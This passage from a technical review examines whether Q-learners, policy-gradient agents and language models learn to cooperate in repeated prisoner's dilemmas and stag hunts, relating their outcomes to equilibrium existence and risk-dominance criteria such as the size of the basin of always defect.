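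With exploration, too much patience can also prevent cooperation. After a defection, a learner facing grim trigger could cooperate in case the other player cooperates by chance, which would restart cooperation. If δ is high enough, the possible gain outweighs the immediate loss, so grim trigger is no longer a best reply to itself and only always defect remains an equilibrium. With little exploration, this can happen only if P−S is less than a third of R−S, which isn't true of any game in the table. Where it does happen, raising δ eliminates cooperation even though it lowers sizeBAD.

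### Populations that can restart

The earlier replicator dynamics had only two strategies, and the size of the basin of always defect was sizeBAD. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) allows many more strategies. Each member of a large population follows a fixed sequence of m moves, then repeats the last move indefinitely. Two partners go through their sequences together until their moves differ, then both start again from the beginning.

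Under these rules, stable cooperation has to begin with a "hazing period" of mutual defection, and a player who betrays a partner has to go through it again from the start. Russell and colleagues compare always defect with the sequence closest to it, here called the late cooperator, which defects in every round except the last and then cooperates. Every other sequence cooperates earlier. Always defect and the late cooperator both exploit it when it does and earn the same against it, so the ratio of their population shares depends only on how they do against each other.

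The boundary between the two is

φ = [(R−P)(δ + δ² + … + δ^(m−1)) − (T−R)] / (P−S).

Russell and colleagues set S to zero, but the formula above includes it, since adding the same number to every payoff does not affect the dynamics. If the share of always defect starts below φ times the share of the late cooperator, it stays below, and the population can never end in universal defection. So when φ is positive and every starting mix is equally likely, the basin of always defect is at most 1/(1+φ).

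At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, this upper limit falls as the sequences get longer.

| Moves in a sequence | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible basin of always defect | 91% | 57% | 45% | 39% | 29% | 27% |

Longer sequences help because they allow a longer hazing period. With three moves, a player who betrays a late cooperator goes through two rounds of mutual defection before the next opportunity. With ten moves, the player goes through nine such rounds, earning R−P less in each than under continued cooperation.

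The last figure in the table is sizeBAD. At a fixed δ, as the sequences get longer, φ approaches the gain from mutual cooperation divided by the loss from cooperating alone, so 1/(1+φ) approaches sizeBAD. Russell and colleagues prove that the basin of always defect shrinks to nothing, but their proof requires both longer sequences and a δ that approaches 1. If δ stays at 0.75, longer sequences lower the upper limit on the basin's size only to 27%, though the actual basin may be smaller.

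The boundary is exact for sequences of three moves when T + P is at least 2R. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and δ = 0.9, φ is 1.42 and the basin of always defect is 41%. SizeBAD is only 0.06 in this game, so an analyst using it would greatly underestimate how often a population limited to short sequences ends up defecting.

Learners that avoid "always defect" may still not cooperate efficiently. With the same payoffs and very patient players, 16 of the 128 possible seven-move sequences sustain cooperation. When Russell and colleagues simulated 100,000 starting mixes for sequences of this length, the sequences with the largest basins had longer hazing periods than necessary. The most efficient sequence stops defecting as early as possible, which makes it easy for the others to exploit.

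Accidental restarts weaken cooperation in the same way as impatience. If partners who agree must still start again with probability ε after each round, δ(1−ε) replaces δ in the formula for φ. With a 25% chance of an accidental restart, even extremely patient players with unlimited sequences have the same 27% limit as players with δ = 0.75.

### Optimistic starting values

A Q-learner's starting values can determine whether it ever tries to cooperate. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that learners with suitable starting values move from always defecting to win-stay-lose-shift. They study self-play, in which one program plays both sides using the same Q-table. Their simplest theorem assumes no exploration, a small enough learning rate and a first state of mutual defection.

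The starting table prefers defection in every state, but it has to be optimistic about cooperation. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the theorem requires the following:

- The entry for cooperating after mutual defection is between 100 and 125.7.
- The entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation is between 125.7 and 160.
- The entry for defecting after mutual defection is below the entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation.

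The limit of 100 is the value of permanent mutual defection, and 160 is the value of permanent mutual cooperation. The middle limit, 125.7, is what a player can expect just after mutual cooperation if the two sides alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation forever.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the table starts with these values:

| Last round | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
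| Both defected | 110 | 130 |
| Both cooperated | 140 | 150 |

The program begins by defecting on both sides. Each round gives a reward of 25, and the entry for defecting falls from 130 towards 100. After 44 rounds it drops below 110, and both sides cooperate. The program still defects after mutual cooperation, so it now alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues call this strategy of cooperating only after mutual defection "lose-shift". The entry for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 150 towards 125.7. After eight rounds of alternation it drops below 140, and from then on the program plays win-stay-lose-shift, cooperating after both mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

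The program switches each time because experience lowers its estimate for defecting, while its estimate for cooperating, which it has not yet tested, stays high. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection had started below 100, the program would never have tried it. The baseline learners of Kasberger and colleagues started far below that value, so they had to rely on random exploration to discover cooperation.

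The theorem requires win-stay-lose-shift to be an equilibrium, so it depends on R and δ. It does not depend on S, because without exploration the two sides always make the same move and neither ever receives the sucker's payoff. Lowering S to −1,000 would raise sizeBAD to 0.97 but would not affect the result.

Bertrand and colleagues extend the theorem to programs that explore. The two sides then sometimes make different moves, so S affects the values in the table. As a practical way to choose starting values, Bertrand and colleagues propose letting the program first learn from completely random play. In this game, that gives every entry for cooperating the same value, 138.5, so the starting values cannot meet the exact conditions listed above. They also depend on S, because each point taken off S lowers those entries by half a point.

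Self-play is a strong assumption. When Kasberger and colleagues gave optimistic starting values to learners with separate tables in this game, almost none cooperated. If only one learner cooperates, it receives 12 and its estimate of the value of cooperating falls. This never happens when a program plays itself without exploration, because both sides make the same choice.

### Noise as a way out of defection

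Learners that start out defecting may still reach cooperation by chance, for example through estimation error. A learner that updates after a short batch of rounds has only rough estimates, which can make cooperation look better than defection when exact estimates would not. According to Martucci and colleagues, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, found that learners with a one-round memory end up cooperating roughly twice as often with such errors as with exact estimates.

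Exploration can also make defection unstable. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyses a Q-learner that plays a one-round game against a copy of itself and updates after large batches. When the learner prefers to defect, exploring at rate ε makes it cooperate with probability ε/2. Suppose its two actions are grim trigger and always defect, with the supergame payoffs given earlier. The paper's stability condition implies that defection is stable only if ε/2 is below sizeBAD. An exploration rate of 6% is enough to make defection unstable at R = 48 and δ = 0.95, but it takes about 54% at R = 40 and δ = 0.75. Only because the learner chooses between whole strategies does this condition depend on S, R and δ exactly as sizeBAD does.

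Meylahn and Schäfer proved that ordinary Q-learners with a one-round memory and constant exploration eventually leave every equilibrium if the learning rate is small enough. Random moves can make an opponent appear to follow any strategy long enough for the learner to learn the best reply to it. The learners therefore keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each strategy is a best reply to some strategy, including always defect and, where it is an equilibrium, win-stay-lose-shift. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that the share of time spent in each pair eventually stops depending on the starting Q-tables, and their simulations support this.

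What matters then is how long the learners stay in each equilibrium. Meylahn and Schäfer estimate this from the smallest lead that the preferred action has in any state, since a small lead is the easiest for random fluctuations to reverse. With negligible exploration, the lead under always defect is P−S in every state. Under win-stay-lose-shift, the smallest lead is the one after mutual cooperation, R(1+δ) − T − δP. Cooperation should take up most of the time when this second lead is larger, which requires

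δ > (T−R+P−S)/(R−P).

This condition is stricter than the risk-dominance threshold because it has the same numerator but a smaller denominator. It is also exactly the condition for win-stay-lose-shift to risk-dominate always defect. At R = 48, the required discount factor δ is 0.65, rising to 0.84 under the full formula with an exploration rate of 10%. At R = 40, the formula gives a value above 1, so no discount factor is high enough. At δ = 0.75, the smallest lead is 1.25 points under win-stay-lose-shift, compared with 13 under always defect.

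This boundary comes from an informal argument, so Meylahn and Schäfer tested it on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learner settings. They ran each combination from ten starting tables for 200 million rounds. The boundary separated mostly cooperative from mostly defecting learners well, scoring between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing the same outcome gets at most 0.5. They varied R and P independently while holding T and S fixed, so the loss from cooperating alone did not just rise and fall with the other incentives. The result adds to Schaefer's evidence that this loss matters to Q-learners.

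The test covered discount factors only up to 0.85, and the actual boundary moved further from the predicted one as δ increased. At R = 40 and δ = 0.95, the formula predicts that defection will dominate, but Kasberger and colleagues found at least 74% cooperation among learners whose exploration rate never fell below 5%.

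## Agents trained by gradient methods

A policy-gradient agent adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly, whereas a Q-learner estimates what each action is worth and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Two policy-gradient agents usually end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even when sizeBAD is so small that people cooperate most of the time.

### How the agent adjusts its probabilities

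With a one-round memory, the agent has five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening round and one for each of the four outcomes of the last round. After a batch of games, it compares the discounted payoffs that followed each of its moves with its average in the same situation. If a move did better than average, the agent makes it slightly more likely there, and if it did worse, slightly less likely. Averaged over many games, each probability changes in proportion to

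(discounted number of visits to the situation) × (value of cooperating there − value of defecting there).

Both values are calculated as if the other agent will keep playing as it does now. Researchers call an agent "naive" if it ignores the other's learning in this way.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained naive agents with T = 0, R = −1, P = −2, S = −3 and δ = 0.96. Here, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. The existence threshold is 0.50, the risk-dominance threshold is 0.67 and sizeBAD is only 0.04.

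### Why the first step leads towards defection

Suppose both agents start out cooperating half the time after every outcome. In every situation, cooperating then earns an agent 1 point less than defecting, because it lowers the current payoff by 1 and doesn't affect the other agent's next move. At δ = 0.96, the discount weights of all rounds add up to 25. The opening round accounts for 1, and the rounds that follow each of the four outcomes account for 6 on average. The gradient is therefore −1 for the opening probability of cooperating and −6 for each of the other four probabilities. If the agent stores its probabilities in the usual logistic form and uses a step size of 0.1, the first update lowers those four from 50% to about 46%.

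With other payoffs, the difference in value at this starting point is

−½ · [(T−R) + (P−S)],

which is negative in every prisoner's dilemma. The discount factor changes the size of the step but never its direction. Because the four probabilities fall together, the agents remain unresponsive to each other, and the next step has the same sign.

Real agents start out at least slightly responsive. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, worked out how responsive the other agent has to be. They define its reciprocity as the probability that it cooperates after a cooperative move minus the probability that it cooperates after a defection. If cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, an extra cooperative move pays only if the other's reciprocity exceeds c/b. Their agents value all rounds equally. With a discount factor, the condition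 becomes

δ × reciprocity > c/b.

Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1, so for it this condition becomes the existence threshold, δ > c/b. A cooperative equilibrium therefore exists when cooperating is the better response to a perfect reciprocator, but an untrained agent rarely meets one. In Foerster and colleagues' game, the required reciprocity is 0.52. An agent whose two response probabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 reaches that level only about 11% of the time.

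The problem gets worse once both agents mostly defect, because they then rarely see what follows a cooperative move and almost stop adjusting how they respond to one.

### Stag hunts in which only the risk changes

The closest test of risk dominance in deep reinforcement learning uses games without this complication. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) trained pairs of policy-gradient agents on a one-round stag hunt. Two hunters got 2 each, and an agent that foraged got 1 whatever the other did. Peysakhovich and Lerer varied g, the payoff to a lone hunter. Hunting together is an equilibrium at every g below 1, so varying g changes the risk of hunting without removing that equilibrium.

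Hunting is the better choice if the other agent hunts with a probability above p* = (1−g)/(2−g). Suppose each agent adjusts its probability of hunting in very small steps, up when the other's probability is above p* and down when it is below, at a speed proportional to the distance from p*. Both agents end up hunting exactly when their starting probabilities sum to more than 2p*. If both start at one half, as untrained agents do here, they end up hunting when hunting is risk-dominant, because risk dominance also assumes an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action.

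Peysakhovich and Lerer also made some agents "prosocial" by training them on the average of both agents' payoffs instead of their own. Doing so halves p* in this game. The table applies the calculation to starting probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1.

| Lone hunter's payoff (g) | p* for a selfish agent | Both selfish | One prosocial | Both prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 78% | 88% | 94% |
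| 0 | 50% | 50% | 72% | 88% |
| −1 | 67% | 22% | 50% | 78% |
| −4 | 83% | 6% | 28% | 65% |
| −9 | 91% | 2% | 20% | 59% |

The last three columns give the chance that the pair learns to hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer's simulations, which used a different form of policy and an adaptive step size, showed the same pattern, with both g and prosociality affecting how often pairs converged on hunting. With two players, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. Peysakhovich and Lerer also proved that the basin of the hunting equilibrium grows with either agent's prosociality. If one agent cares enough about the other's payoff, hunting is the only stable outcome.

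*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) reports a similar experiment in a game with the same incentives. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, rarely learned to hunt, and their chance of doing so fell as the penalty for hunting alone grew. The paper also proves an upper limit on that chance, equal to 1 − p*². At g = −4 the limit is 31%, well above the 6% in the table, because it includes every start in which at least one agent is above p*.

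Gradient learners can reach the risk-dominant equilibrium when they choose between whole strategies and still defect in a repeated game where cooperation is strongly risk-dominant. If Foerster and colleagues' agents had chosen once per game between grim trigger and always defect, p* would have been 0.04, and over 99% of random starts would have led to cooperation. Their naive agents instead adjusted a probability of cooperating for each situation, and they cooperated about 2% of the time in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An untrained agent is equally likely to make either move, which is very different from being equally likely to follow either strategy.

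Peysakhovich and Lerer also studied games in which agents move around a grid or play a version of Atari Pong. More risk generally meant less coordination in these games too, but the payoffs in the two equilibria could not explain every failure to coordinate. When the stag ran away from the agents, they never learned to hunt it, even at moderate penalties, because random movement hardly ever brought both of them onto it together.

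### Lowering the risk by sharing payoffs

Prosocial training changes the payoffs agents try to maximise, and so changes the game they are learning. The benefit depends on which agents are prosocial and whom they are connected to. Among five agents connected in a star, making only the central one prosocial greatly improved the chance that all five hunted. When all five were connected to each other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In a game where the lowest individual effort determined the whole group's success, coordination stayed poor even with five prosocial agents.

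If the agents in a prisoner's dilemma share enough of their payoffs with each other, the dilemma disappears. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) proposes measuring the largest share of their own payoffs that agents can keep while all of them prefer to cooperate. In Foerster and colleagues' game, that share is two-thirds. An agent that keeps less than this gains by cooperating even in a single round, because its share of the 2 points the other agent receives is larger than its share of the 1 point it gives up.

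Milder sharing widens the basin. If each agent keeps 80% of its own payoff and receives 20% of the other's, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 0.4 points and the other's cooperation raises it by 1.4. The required reciprocity falls from 0.52 to 0.30, and about 25% of random strategies meet it instead of 11%. But if neither agent responds to the other at all, each still loses 0.4 points by cooperating, so its first learning step is towards defection.

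Agents can also learn to give some of their payoff to the other player. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), this option made agents more likely to reach the best equilibrium in several coordination games. In the stag hunt, gifting helped most when the risk was high, though the gifts then had to be larger. When the risk was low, it slightly reduced coordination, perhaps because the extra actions made exploration harder.

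Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a selfish partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma. A prosocial agent also normally has to observe what the others earn. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) relaxes that requirement: its agents estimate others' outcomes by reference to themselves. These agents started and sustained cooperation in all three games tested, although agents that saw the true payoffs were more efficient in one of them, a shared-resource harvesting game.

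### Anticipating the other agent's learning

Other remedies change the learner instead of the payoffs. In Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, each agent maximises the payoff it would get after the other agent takes one naive learning step. A naive first agent climbs the gradient of V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where V₁ is its expected payoff and θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that determine the two agents' probabilities. A LOLA agent climbs the gradient of V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the other agent's predicted step, and accounts for the effect of θ₁ on Δθ₂.

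This gives an agent a reason to become more reciprocal before reciprocity directly raises its own score. If an unresponsive agent raises its reciprocity to 0.1, the other agent loses a net 0.81 points each time it cooperates, instead of 1. The other agent's next step towards defection is then smaller, which benefits the first agent. A naive agent's update does not account for this effect.

The table shows the results of 50 training runs for each kind of learner. In this game, the cooperation rates can be calculated from the average payoffs.

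| Learners | Gradients | Payoff per round | Cooperation | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | exact | −1.98 | 2% | 20.8% |
| LOLA | exact | −1.06 | 94% | 81.0% |
| Naive | estimated from play | −1.98 | 2% | 20.0% |
| LOLA | estimated from play | −1.17 | 83% | 66.4% |

Foerster and colleagues describe the last column as the probability that agents play tit-for-tat. The column cannot be the share of runs that ended in lasting cooperation, because if a fifth of the naive runs had ended that way, their average payoff would have been about −1.8.

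An agent that cares only about its own payoff also has reason to adopt LOLA, because a LOLA agent earned more per round than a naive agent against both types of opponent. Against a naive agent, it earned −1.28 rather than −1.99, and against a LOLA agent, −1.04 rather than −1.54.

The original LOLA method needs the other agent's parameters or an estimate of them. In a grid game where agents cooperate by leaving coins of the other agent's colour, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour when they had access to the parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them. *COLA* (2022) points out that the method is also inconsistent, because when two LOLA agents play each other, each assumes that the other is naive. *LOQA* (2024) describes a further successor, POLA, designed so that the result no longer depends on how the agent's policy is parameterised.

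### Learning from opponents that learn

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, removed the need to know the other agent's parameters or learning rule. Their agent plays a long series of games against an opponent that updates its strategy between games. The agent remembers the whole series, and training credits its early moves with the payoffs from later games. It can therefore discover by trial and error how its behaviour changes what the opponent learns.

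Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners by rewarding them just enough to make them cooperate more, while keeping the larger share of the gains. When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. Groups containing both naive and learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate, even when every agent started by always defecting. Groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting, because no agent could observe another one learning. Meulemans and colleagues found these patterns with exact gradients in 32 runs and reproduced them with neural networks in five runs.

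The same account explains when LOLA agents cooperate. They do so if they look only a few learning steps ahead. If they look many steps ahead, the opponent each agent imagines becomes too easy to influence, and each tries to extort the other.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced this kind of influence to a simpler rule. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average in that situation. The rule makes actions that benefit the other agent more likely if the agent's own past advantages have been positive on balance, and less likely if they have been negative. The agent learns a form of reciprocity. They proved that earlier methods for influencing opponents do the same thing implicitly.

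*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies Advantage Alignment to language models. In every social dilemma tested, ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning drove the models' payoffs to the level of greedy play. The researchers therefore used Advantage Alignment to train models to cooperate and resist exploitation. How models behave when they are only prompted to play is a separate question.

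### Training against varied opponents

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without any special treatment of the other agent's learning. Their agents were small recurrent neural networks that remembered the whole 100-round game. Each played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with five random cooperation probabilities. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

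Across ten runs, agents learned to cooperate with each other under both training algorithms tested. They defected when Weis and colleagues removed the random opponents or revealed each opponent's identity. An agent facing an unknown opponent has to work out during the game how that opponent plays, and adapt. This makes it open to extortion, and two agents trying to extort each other become more cooperative, as in Meulemans and colleagues' experiments. When Weis and colleagues tested the mutual extortion stage separately, one algorithm was unstable, and some pairs went back to defecting.

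Variation in learning speed can have a similar effect. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that all played each other at b/c = 2, starting from random strategies. When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, all ended up defecting. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, the population learned to almost always reciprocate cooperation and to forgive about half of defections.

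Fast learners defect first in these mixed populations. Against a population of defectors, an agent's tendency to cooperate after a defection falls 999 times as fast under the gradient as its tendency to cooperate after cooperation. Slow learners that reach this stage late therefore stop forgiving but continue to reciprocate, and the others can learn from playing against them. Adding a little noise to a population with equal learning rates also produced cooperation, but an isolated pair of noisy learners still defected.

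### How much these methods enlarge the basin

Few of these studies measure a basin directly. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) did so by starting agents from each point of a 21 × 21 grid of hunting probabilities in a stag hunt. Ordinary policy gradient led to joint hunting from 27.0% of the points. Adding a term for the agent's influence on the other's learning raised this to 42.6%, and every point that had led to joint hunting still did. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the share of successful runs rose from 8% to between 32% and 37%. A term for the agent's influence on its own later learning had no effect by itself.

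Follow-up experiments with neural networks were inconclusive. In a cooperative cooking game, the median score was zero for every method, and one exceptional run produced most of the apparent benefit. In the neural version of the prisoner's dilemma, every method ended in defection.

The learner's attitude to risk can also decide the outcome. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), more risk-averse agents learned to hunt hare and less risk-averse ones learned to hunt stag. The payoffs were 4 each for hunting stag together, 2 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. With these payoffs p* is one half, so neither equilibrium was strictly risk-dominant, and a small change in the learner could change which equilibrium it learned.

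### The payoffs that nobody varied

Foerster, Meulemans, Weis and their colleagues all used the same prisoner's dilemma, apart from a constant added to every payoff. Wolfe and Plotkin's main simulation also used it, with the payoffs halved. At the discount factors that Foerster and Weis used, this game meets both criteria for cooperation by a wide margin: a cooperative equilibrium exists, and it is risk-dominant. Naive agents defect anyway, which counts against both criteria as predictors for gradient learners, and the success of the remedies cannot show which criterion predicts better. The checks by Shcherbinin and colleagues varied the learning method and the definition of success, but not the payoffs.

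Wolfe and Plotkin varied b/c and found that cooperation became more common as it rose. Similarly, *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) found that raising R enlarges the basin of mutual cooperation for learners that respond to the other's last move. Neither result separates the criteria, because raising b/c or R lowers both thresholds, which are c/b and 2c/(b+c) in Wolfe and Plotkin's game. Their agents do not discount the future, so both criteria predict cooperation whenever b is greater than c. More variation in learning rates allowed populations to cooperate at lower values of b/c, but at some ratios above 1 no amount of variation produced cooperation.

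The stag-hunt experiments varied how much an agent loses by cooperating alone while preserving the cooperative equilibrium, but their agents did not respond to earlier moves. None of these studies varied this loss in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by lowering S while keeping T, R, P and δ fixed.

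## Language models as players

Q-learners and policy-gradient agents acquire their strategies by playing, whereas a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, including accounts of the prisoner's dilemma and advice on how to play it. In most experiments its parameters stay fixed during play, and it adapts only to the rules and, usually, the moves so far, which are given in the prompt. Its play therefore reflects its training and what it infers from the prompt, rather than the outcome of learning the game from scratch.

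A language model could still follow the risk criteria, either by calculating what each strategy is worth or by imitating people, whose cooperation depends on sizeBAD. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the payoffs and δ.

### GPT-3.5 in the twelve games

In the 2023 version of their paper, Kasberger and colleagues had pairs of GPT-3.5 agents, based on the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, play the same twelve games as their Q-learners and people. They ran 250 ten-round conversations for each game. In neutral wording, they told the model to maximise its total points and that the game would continue after each round with probability δ. The model had to answer control questions correctly before it played. The table shows how often it cooperated.

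| R | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 76% | 76% | 79% | 75% |
| 40 | 81% | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| 48 | 75% | 78% | 82% | 81% |

GPT-3.5 cooperated 76% of the time in the game with no cooperative equilibrium, 79% where cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, and 79% where it is risk-dominant. People cooperated 8%, 20% and 67% of the time in the corresponding cases. GPT-3.5's cooperation rate varied by only 7 percentage points across games, and its rank correlation with sizeBAD was about 0.5, compared with 0.965 for Q-learners. The estimated share of agents that always defect was between 4% and 8% in every game.

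### Stating a chance is not the same as using it

According to Anwar and Georgalos, GPT-4 did not respond to changes in the continuation probability either. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* that telling GPT-4 the game might end, however small the chance, made it defect in every round.

A model may also misread the probability that the game continues. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), by Payne and Alloui-Cros, includes a Google Gemini model's explanation for cooperating when each round had a 75% chance of being the last. Gemini gave the expected length as four rounds, but it is 1.33. With the payoffs in that game (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the true δ of 0.25 is too low for any cooperative equilibrium. If δ were 0.75, the expected length would be four rounds, sizeBAD would be 0.20 and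 cooperation would be risk-dominant. Gemini also cited tit-for-tat's success in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so its choice rested partly on recognising a famous game.

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated with six language models an experiment that Dal Bó had run with people. They told the models either the chance that the game would continue or its exact length. With payoffs of T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10, the existence threshold is 0.54 and the risk-dominance threshold is 0.67, so raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 crosses both.

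| Player | Exactly one round | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 9% | 27% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 31% | 48% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 3% | 23% | 14% |
| o1 | 0% | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

"Exactly one round" and "δ = 0" describe the same game. People treated the two descriptions alike, but the models overall cooperated 16% of the time under the first and 33% under the second. Mentioning further rounds seems to have encouraged some models to cooperate even when the chance of another round was zero. Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 left their overall cooperation rate unchanged at 38%.

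Differences between models are much larger than any effect of δ. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, almost always defected, even at δ = 0.75, where cooperation is risk-dominant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always cooperated whenever the prompt gave a chance that the game would continue. Behaviour also seems to change between model generations. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defected in single-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning switched on.

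### Varying δ and the cost of cooperating

Pal and colleagues came closest to testing the criteria jointly on more capable models. They used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3, all released in 2024 or 2025. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each outcome of the previous round, rather than observing actual games. The options were called L and R, but a model could still recognise the game because the payoffs were again the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0.

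They set δ to 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. SizeBAD is at most 0.14 at the three higher values. At δ = 0.5, cooperating with a grim-trigger player and defecting on one are both worth 6 points, so a cooperative equilibrium barely exists. SizeBAD is 1 there, because any doubt that the other player is using grim trigger makes defecting better.

Claude and Llama each gave the same strategy at every δ. Llama played grim trigger, and Claude played "Forgiver", which cooperates unless the other player exploited it in the last round. As δ fell, Gemini cooperated less readily in the first round and after mutual cooperation, while GPT-5 cooperated less readily after mutual defection and after exploiting the other player. Llama's behaviour at δ = 0.5 fits the existence threshold better than the risk criteria, but it may only reflect a default, since it never changed with δ.

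Claude's strategy, Forgiver, shows that a model can cooperate outside equilibrium. A player who always defects against Forgiver gets 5 and 1 in alternate rounds. That averages 3, the same as cooperating, but the 5 comes first, so always defecting earns more whenever the game might end. At δ = 0.5, it is worth 7.33 points, compared with 6 for cooperating. Two copies of Claude would still cooperate throughout, because neither tries defecting.

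In a separate test, Pal and colleagues varied x, the number of points a player gains in a round by defecting instead of cooperating. They set R = 10, S = 0, T = 10 + x and P = x, and told the models only that the game would last several rounds. Most models became less cooperative as x rose. When x was high, Gemini opened with defection and GPT-5 came close to always defecting. Claude kept playing Forgiver up to x = 9. At that value, an opponent who always defected against Forgiver would average 14 points a round, compared with 10 for mutual cooperation.

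Gemini and GPT-5 respond in the direction that both criteria predict. As in Wolfe and Plotkin's game, both thresholds rise with the cost of cooperating, so this test cannot distinguish between the two criteria.

### Helping strangers

The donation game in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. One agent can give another a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. The two never meet again, and agents switch roles as they change partners, so a donor can be repaid only by someone who has heard about its donation. If everyone can observe or hear about past behaviour, a cooperative equilibrium exists when the discount factor is at least c/b. A donor whom nobody repays loses c, so changing c to vary the risk of donating also changes the threshold c/b.

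Zhu and colleagues tested eight models at discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99. Cooperation rose with the discount factor in most of them, most clearly in reasoning models. This is better evidence than the earlier experiments provided that language models can take the future into account, but it does not show whether they also respond to risk.

Zhu and colleagues also tested agents that received no information about strangers' past behaviour, which leaves defection as the only equilibrium. DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and Llama 4 Maverick never donated, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite donated 8% of the time and GPT-4o mini 36%. They conclude that reasoning models respond more to incentives but are not inherently uncooperative, while chat models often cooperate when doing so does not benefit them.

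In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) also varied whether partners could reward each other. Five small open models played 100 rounds with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, against either a fixed opponent or changing opponents. In an earlier experiment with these payoffs, people cooperated 56% of the time with fixed partners and 29% with changing ones.

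Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round with both fixed and changing partners. Gemma 7B fell only from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing ones, and Falcon 7B stayed above 87% in both conditions. Contrary to the expected pattern, Phi Mini MoE and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with changing partners, with Phi rising from 28% to 50%. These results suggest a strong default, but the prompt may have contributed. The prompt described each model as a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies and allowed only a one-letter answer. The models in the changing-partner condition also faced opponents without memory, so matching was not the only difference between the conditions.

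### When the instructions outweigh the incentives

Adding one sentence to the prompt can change a model's strategy more than a large change in δ. When Pal and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always. Llama played grim trigger, and GPT-5 played a randomised version of win-stay-lose-shift. When they instead told the models to think about fair outcomes, all five became highly cooperative.

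The risk criteria assume that a player cares only about its own expected points, so experiments are hard to compare when only some of them instruct the model to do so. Without that instruction, a model might cooperate because it misjudged the risk or because it was pursuing something else. Kasberger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the instruction, and it still cooperated.

How models play also depends on details that leave the incentives unchanged. Multiplying every payoff by the same number changes neither the threshold nor sizeBAD, yet *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that it changes the models' play. The language of the prompt also has an effect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) presents the payoffs as written rules instead of a matrix because earlier work found that this made answers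 less dependent on format.

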